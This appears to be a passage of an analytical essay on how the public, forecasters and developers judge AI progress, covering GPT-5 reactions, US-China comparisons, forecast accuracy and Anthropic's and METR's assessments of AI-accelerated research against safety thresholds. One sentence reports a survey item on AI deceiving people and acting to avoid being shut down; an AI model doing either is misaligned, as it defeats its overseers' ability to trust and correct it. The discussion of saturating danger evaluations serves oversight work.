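where r is the model's horizon divided by the length of the task. On tasks that the original model completes half the time, the next model would succeed 60% of the time and the eighth 96%.

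At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a user would need to give each model about 390 tasks to detect the improvement from 50% to 60%. Detecting the improvement from 50% to 96% would take about 13 tasks per model, so someone who skips the seven releases in between could see it within days.

People who notice each step may still underestimate the total. Eight successive gains of 50% compound to a 25-fold increase, but someone who adds them gets 400%, which is only a fivefold increase. The students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers also guessed far too low, but no one has tested whether people make the same mistake with AI models.

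Real releases improve by uneven amounts, and how people judge each one depends on what they compare it with. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes, and METR's estimates for o3 have ranged from about 92 to 110 minutes. The last row below assumes that a person took Altman's promise to mean a full day of expert work.

| Compared with | Horizon | GPT-5's horizon relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| o3, the recent model | 92 to 110 minutes | about 1.25 to 1.5 times |
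| GPT-4, from March 2023 | 5 minutes | about 25 times |
| The promise | 8 hours | 0.29 times |

GPT-5 was thus a small step, a huge advance and a letdown, and all three verdicts are accurate. People go wrong when they treat one as the answer to a different question, for example by concluding that AI has stopped improving because GPT-5 fell short of what was promised.

Exaggerated promises can also make later progress harder to describe. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Glover's warning that if "superintelligence" comes to mean slightly more capable models, people will "massively underestimate" how much progress there might be.

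### Judging today's AI by an old model

People who rarely try new models can make the opposite mistake and judge current AI by one they used long ago, or by a weaker free version. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu of confusing names, and few did. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's figures for the share of users who used reasoning models each day:

| Users | Before GPT-5 | Just after its release |
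|---|---|---|
| Free | less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus, at $20 a month | 7% | 24% |

Almost a year after OpenAI announced o1, fewer than one in ten Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a typical day. More will have tried one at some point, and many requests don't need one. But the figures support Mollick's observation that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they were stuck on GPT-4o.

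Fast Company (2025) used the same data to explain why OpenAI and the public saw the launch so differently. OpenAI's staff knew what reasoning models could do, while most users knew only the default model. This probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain the complaints of people who had relied on o3 and lost it. GPT-5 should if anything have seemed a bigger advance to users of the default model, as long as the switch gave them the reasoning version.

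An outdated impression becomes more misleading as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every four months, as they recently have, an impression that was accurate a year ago is now too low by a factor of eight, and one from two years ago by a factor of 64. Someone who tries every release at least has recent experience of what the models can do, even if the improvements are hard to notice. Someone who gave up in 2024 has no reason to revise their opinion unless they try again or trust someone who has.

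### Ways to correct the judgement

Hiding the model's name is the most common remedy. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding names or measuring people's expectations alongside their ratings. They tested neither, and they say it is still unclear how much hiding names helps.

A placebo control would measure the effect of the name directly. Testers would give people the old and new models, each sometimes labelled as old and sometimes as new. Suppose the average ratings were:

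| | Labelled old | Labelled new |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| New model | 5.4 | 6.0 |

With honest labels, the new model would appear 1.0 point better, with 0.4 of that coming from the model and 0.6 from the label. Kosch and colleagues recommend this kind of control for new interfaces, where researchers compare a working system with one that only claims to have the new feature.

To avoid missing gradual progress, people can compare each release with the same old model. Capability indexes already do something similar, but no one has tested whether this makes users' own impressions more accurate. The comparison also requires the old model to remain available. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and o3 from ChatGPT, ordinary users could no longer check whether GPT-5 was worse. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI later scheduled that access to end in February 2026.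 Saving the old model's answers helps, but only with prompts it has already answered.

Predictions are most useful when people write them down before a release and make them specific enough to be proved wrong. "It will reconcile last year's accounts with no more than two errors" is better than "it will be much smarter". A written prediction stops people from changing their standard once they have seen the model or heard others' opinions, but it does not correct their impression of the result. The programmers in METR's first trial recorded their forecasts and still misjudged AI's effect afterwards. The mistake was clear only from the timings, so predictions need to be checked against measured results.

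Repeating the same tasks with both models is the best tested of these methods. Researchers used it in 2023 to detect changes in ChatGPT that users could only suspect. But choosing tasks that the old model failed can exaggerate an improvement, and choosing prompts that it answered very well can hide one. Tversky and Kahneman note that children who do best on one version of a test usually do somewhat worse on another, because their first scores were partly luck. The old model would probably also do worse on its best prompts if it were given them again.

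Old prompts can also hide part of a new model's advantage, as they did with DALL-E 3. A fair comparison therefore needs some tasks that use the original prompts and others where people can change their approach, with the same time allowed for each model.

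## What the public and policymakers conclude about progress

Few voters or officials will give the same tasks to two models. Most form their view of AI from the news, other people and whichever chatbot they use. Researchers can check these views against capability measurements from about the same date.

### Surveys of the public

The survey that most closely matches a measurement compares two countries rather than two generations of a model. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Respondents could say that the US was more advanced in developing AI overall, that China was, that the two were about equal, or that they weren't sure (questionnaire, Pew Research Center, 2026).

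| | US ahead | About equal | China ahead | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Chatbot users | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Non-users | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

Eight weeks earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best US models (CAISI, 2026). Only 12% of adults gave the answer that fits this result. Among those with an opinion, the share was 18%, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

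Chatbot users were more willing than non-users to give an opinion, but they were just as likely to name China. Using ChatGPT every day does not show someone how it compares with a Chinese model they have never used.

Not all of the 36% are clearly wrong, though, because "developing" AI could include robots, factories or the speed of improvement, none of which CAISI measured. Asking which country had the most capable model would have been a better test.

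Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested knowledge of capabilities more directly. In autumn 2025, the polling firm asked 2,000 US adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, when it would get them, or whether it never would. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI could translate and recommend films. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. The high scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. The firm ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and some of the answers counted as right are debatable.

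The right answers to questions about AI also go out of date. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes an older quiz in which 79% of people got a question wrong because they believed AI could write basic software by itself. That answer would be right today, so someone who never changed their mind would have become correct as the models improved.

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, described in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. That was true of every model before and since, so this answer can't show whether people noticed mistakes becoming rarer. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, but people can hear a lot about AI without knowing what it can do.

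None of these surveys tested legislators or officials. Evidence about their views comes mostly from public statements, which are weaker than survey answers because officials may make them to defend a policy or pressure a rival.

### DeepSeek and the gap with the US

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that China had caught up. According to *Obsolete*, the model set off a trillion-dollar fall in technology stocks. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz called R1 a good model but "substantially behind the frontier".

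That September, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which compared three of them, including R1, with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

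This evaluation doesn't settle whether people misjudged R1 in January, because its US models included GPT-5 and Opus 4, which came out months after R1 and would have made any January model look weak. OpenAI had announced its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, and when CAISI later plotted the best US and Chinese models over time, the US lead tended to be about eight months. R1 therefore narrowed the gap less than panicked observers believed, though a lag of some months is much smaller than many people had assumed before January.

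The 2026 evaluation also shows that a model can appear as capable as its rivals when it isn't. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found its capabilities closer to those of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics competitions | 92–95% | 96–97% |
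| Abstract puzzles, not public | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 60% | 44% |

The first two tests are nearly saturated. The other two can still show a difference, and their questions aren't public, so developers can't train on them.

CAISI combined its test results using the same family of methods as the Epoch Capabilities Index. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison at 1,260, should succeed on that task about 93% of the time.

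CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out one kind of bias. But it weighted five fields equally, even though two of them each relied on a single test of V4 Pro. The model did poorly on both tests, so giving those fields less weight would have shortened the estimated lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine.

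An eight-month lag behind the best AI model can be described as either "closing the gap" or "trailing far behind." If time horizons double every four months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those the best model can handle. But it can also do everything the best model could do eight months ago, which may be what matters for its usefulness or its dangers.

The reaction to R1 has recurred. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released by Moonshot AI in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts suggested that the gap between US and Chinese models could shrink to weeks, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described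 US policy as at a crossroads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) notes that Moonshot said K3 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable. However, a joint US–UK government study found K3 well behind US models in hacking. In September, the headline of the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap.

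### GPT-5 and the supposed wall

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, headlines collected by Obsolete understated progress instead. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and called artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) overhyped. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, reported that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

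Mowshowitz argued that the same kinds of influence that had pushed people to overrate DeepSeek pushed them to underrate a model in this case.

| | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People thought it had cost only $6 million | People assumed it had cost far more than it did |
| First experience | A clean app that showed the model's reasoning | Usage caps, missing models and a broken switch |
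| Style and version | A fresh style made it seem better | People judged the fast version instead of the reasoning one |
| Timing | Well placed among other releases | Earlier models had already delivered the most visible gains |
| Story | China had momentum | OpenAI had lost it |

Mowshowitz's parallel between the reactions to R1 and GPT-5 is persuasive about why first impressions mislead, but he chose the similarities afterwards, and people made a different mistake in each case. They misjudged how capable R1 was compared with its rivals, whereas with GPT-5 they wrongly inferred the speed of the whole field from one release.

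The case for a slowdown had some support, though. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it. Gary Marcus argued that GPT-5 had been the central test of making models better by making them bigger, and that the approach had failed. Even Obsolete, which rejected the claim that progress had hit a wall, conceded that the gain in time horizon from GPT-4 was somewhat smaller than the previous gain, though it also took five months less.

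Wildeford took a middle position, which has held up well. Projecting earlier trends, Wildeford had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, so progress was on trend. But when OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought that reasoning models might improve extremely fast, in which case GPT-5 should have been a leap. It wasn't, so anyone who had expected such rapid progress was right to lower their expectations.

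Another reason for the disagreement, according to Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, is that progress looks slowest in the fast, cheap models that most people use, faster in models that reason at length, and faster still in expensive versions and unreleased models. Public statements can also be weak evidence, as the Financial Times's quotation of Brundage shows. The newspaper first quoted him as saying it was natural that people would focus on applications rather than AGI. It left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and added it only after he complained.

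It is unclear whether the mistaken view of GPT-5 changed policy. Obsolete noted that Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China soon after Sacks's post. The Financial Times quoted a think-tank researcher who linked the administration's drive to export American AI to a changed belief about how suddenly AGI might arrive. But Mowshowitz, who was just as alarmed by the talk of failure, replied that Sacks had been saying the same thing since joining the administration and that its priorities were months old. If so, GPT-5 gave officials an argument for a policy they had already chosen. The order of events fits this explanation at least as well as the claim that GPT-5 changed policy.

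### Capability and politics in 2026

Officials had difficulty judging Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, because only a small number of trusted organisations could use it. Most had to rely on what Anthropic and the few testers reported. METR's measurements would have given some support to a strong reaction. In late April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours, and on 8 May it put Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. But any alarm among officials in April could have come from the reports, from the unusual decision to restrict access, or from both.

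President Trump called AI risk a "hoax" that September, the same month an AI model solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and announced a task force on AI weeks later, in October. He may have learned something about what the models could do, but the change in his statements doesn't establish that.

His earlier statements make this inference doubtful. Pew Research Center quotes him as saying that the US "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Someone who thinks AI is enormously capable but the fears about it are exaggerated can come to take those fears more seriously without changing their view of how capable any model is.

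There were also political reasons to act. Bryson Gillette found in 2025 that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and the task force came a month before the midterm elections. A new policy or tone is therefore not enough to show that views of capability changed. Better evidence would be a new claim about what models can do, tied to a particular test or demonstration, especially if the claim was inconvenient for the person making it.

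### How forecasters did

Forecasts leave a clearer record than speeches because they include numbers and dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

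| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score. For an event that happened, the score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave it, so a perfect score is zero. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters would score about 0.95 and specialists 0.84, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25. The four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

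The same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they didn't doubt all new technology. Across the short-run questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat simply extending the current trend.

Later AI forecasts were also mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd's own forecasts, in the first two rows below, were higher than most.

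| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

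The time-horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, when Mythos Preview already existed but METR had either just published a figure for it or not yet done so. The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, the average rate since 2019. The recent rate of one every four months would have given about six hours. The panel's answers are therefore consistent with knowing the long-run trend but giving too little weight to its acceleration.

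Mathematics surprised forecasters most. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. The 60% forecast allowed for an early solution, but if the experts thought the chance was the same each year until a solution came, they gave the first year only about a 6% chance.

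Some predictions instead overestimated the pace of progress, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%. At 75%, progress that the scenario expected in 12 months takes 16. Both work at the organisation that published the scenario, and the 70% to 90% that Todd cites comes from the same organisation's blog. Todd judged the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic, with things they promised in six months taking six to 18.

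Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

### Why forecasting differs from perceiving

To perceive progress correctly, a person needs to know what models can do now and what earlier ones could do. A forecast also needs the future rate of improvement. If h₀ is today's time horizon and D the doubling time in months, the horizon after T months is

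h(T) = h₀ · 2^(T/D).

People can misperceive today's horizon, h₀, or misforecast its growth by getting the doubling time, D, wrong. Suppose D is four months. Someone who knows h₀ but believes D is seven months will underestimate next year's horizon by a factor of 2.4. Someone who knows D but whose estimate of h₀ is a year old is already too low by a factor of eight, and will still be next year.

People can be good at forecasting AI progress and bad at judging current models, or the reverse. Wildeford predicted GPT-5's time horizon from a trend line before anyone outside OpenAI could measure it, which required no experience with the model. A programmer who has used every release may know exactly what the latest one can do but have no idea what the next one will do. Skill at forecasting also doesn't carry over to every question. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost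 no correlation with views on long-run risks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed a forecast in 2026 while keeping much the same view of current models. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

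Mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalled that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Progress is easier to see in mathematics than in most fields because people generally agree on which problems are hard and whether a proof is right.

This kind of reasoning is weakest when it extends from mathematics to other fields, and Patel addresses the problem. He concedes that AI has progressed more on problems with checkable answers, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. A laboratory wants changes that make training cheaper or models better, and it can test a proposed change by running it. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was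 progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

It is still uncertain how much of AI research consists of such checkable tasks. METR's staff found that none of the tests models designed for them were useful, which suggests that some of the work depends on judgement that is harder to train. Patel's forecast still holds if this part is small or improves along with the rest.

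One reader who used AI at work every day objected that it was nothing like what the essay described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed, and still held that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness. The reader was describing what models can do now, while Patel was predicting what they will do once they speed up their own development.

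Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that such a speed-up is possible but thinks there is too little evidence for it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main question is whether better AI could use a fixed stock of computing power efficiently enough to produce still better AI, in a feedback loop that repeats many times before the gains run out. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

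Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the chance is over 50%. He and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even a 20% chance calls for a plan. They also made testable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

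## Deciding whether a dangerous gain has occurred

A developer about to release a model has to decide, before many people have used it, whether it can now do something dangerous. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Another, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that does AI research, because such a model could speed up the development of its successors.

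Developers usually test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by trying to show that it hasn't. If the dangerous ability is running a research project for several weeks, they set tasks that take a few hours. A model that fails these is nowhere near the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it, since the tasks are easier by design. Once every new model passes, developers can no longer use the tests to rule out the dangerous ability.

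Outside testers have the same problem. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

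Developers then turn to the opinions of their staff, who know what the job involves and have used the model on longer tasks than any test includes.

### Sixteen people and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinion to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests of independent work had saturated, so it surveyed 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

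Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five again and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one unclear. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

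METR's most serious objection to the survey itself was that "under 50%" is too broad, because someone who thinks there is a 1% chance gives the same answer as someone who thinks there is a 49% chance. METR also doubted that the employees could judge this well, since the programmers in its own trial had been wrong about whether AI sped them up. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge how much better it could do with improved software.

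METR considered its other objections to the survey minor. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have anchored people towards low answers. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the fifteen employees at random, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 18% of all staff disagreeing.

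Contacting only the people who gave high answers can also bias a result. Suppose three of the 16 really think the chance is 50% or more, and everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, five people give a high answer, about half of them by mistake. Following up with those five corrects the mistaken high answers but leaves any mistaken low answers in place. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

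METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic's decision was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came only after the release.

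### The fourfold gain with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a larger step than most. For this model, Anthropic's threshold was whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one. This threshold addresses another of METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 report, that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the direction and AI did everything else.

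Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Mythos Preview in April, describes gains above the company's previous trend. Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff this time, two more than for Opus 4.6. Staff also estimated how much AI raised their productivity, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4x, according to AI Futures. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience.

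Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be as well off without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. AI Futures assumed in its own forecasting model that AI only doubled the speed of coding, and Kwa had used Anthropic's code output to estimate a gain of about 2.5 times.

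Even a true fourfold gain would not mean that models were improving four times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training, and faster researchers directly affect only the methods. To find better methods, they also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making labour L times as productive speeds up the search for methods by only √L. The overall speed-up is then

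A = s · √L + (1 − s),

where s is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. Cotra's figures imply that s is between one half and two thirds. A fourfold gain in labour would therefore make progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.5 would make it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Staff could have reported a fourfold gain accurately and Anthropic could still have been right that progress had not doubled.

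Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it was concerned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The policy's thresholds did not require it to withhold the model. People at Anthropic noticed this gain without a threshold to prompt them, probably because the gain was so large, but smaller gains are easier to miss.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

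By August, the possible doubling of progress had become harder to dismiss. In a new Risk Report on its models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

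A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the estimate but did not show how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

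A small team from METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results:

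| Analysis | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 may have arisen because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that the benchmarks were saturating.

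METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, and thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

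Readers cannot check the whole case because Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

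Outsiders who compared only public models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public releases alone could be interpreted as showing a single jump, Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models made that interpretation much harder to defend. The acceleration also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

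### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR also reviewed part of the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous.

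Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 policy, Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

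Cotra found further support in employees' informal reports. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping progress at double speed requires an ever larger gain in labour. Cotra estimated, with great uncertainty, that this required a gain of perhaps 10 times, and Anthropic employees were reporting about 12 times. This support is weak, because employees had probably overestimated their own gains in the spring.

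Anthropic did not go as far as Cotra. In its IPO filing that same week, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, it still did not treat the threshold as crossed. In a section of his review titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz strongly disagreed.

The benchmark data can't settle the dispute. If the errors in METR's main estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor is above two is a little over one in three. METR also had evidence it could not publish, which might justify a higher or lower figure.

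The wording of the policy leaves further room for disagreement:

- The baseline in the policy is the fastest sustained rate, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest rate was 10% above the average, 1.9 becomes about 1.7. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and 1.9 is too low.
- The policy concerns overall capabilities, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Progress on work that needs judgement may be slower.
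- If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. This matters only if the policy requires AI to double the pace by itself, and "plausibly attributable" suggests that it doesn't.
- An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. A company that says it may imminently meet the threshold has come close to saying that it expects to.

The public evidence shows that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but not which side it was on. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the policy, but it is more definite than METR's data can support. Anthropic's position in August was defensible on the number alone, but each new estimate made it harder to defend.

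### Whether small steps add up unnoticed

Those estimates rose gradually. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times followed in November. Someone who compared each estimate only with the previous one would have seen two small increases, neither of which crossed a threshold.

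Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic generally gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable than the old one, and then decides by "vibes" whether it has crossed a threshold. He adds that this usually produces good decisions.

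Anthropic's written rules partly address the complaint. The thresholds are fixed levels rather than increases over the previous model. The policy also requires a new risk discussion when a model is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, so the gains from several small releases between reports should be counted together. But each new report resets the baseline, and the policy doesn't quantify "significantly".

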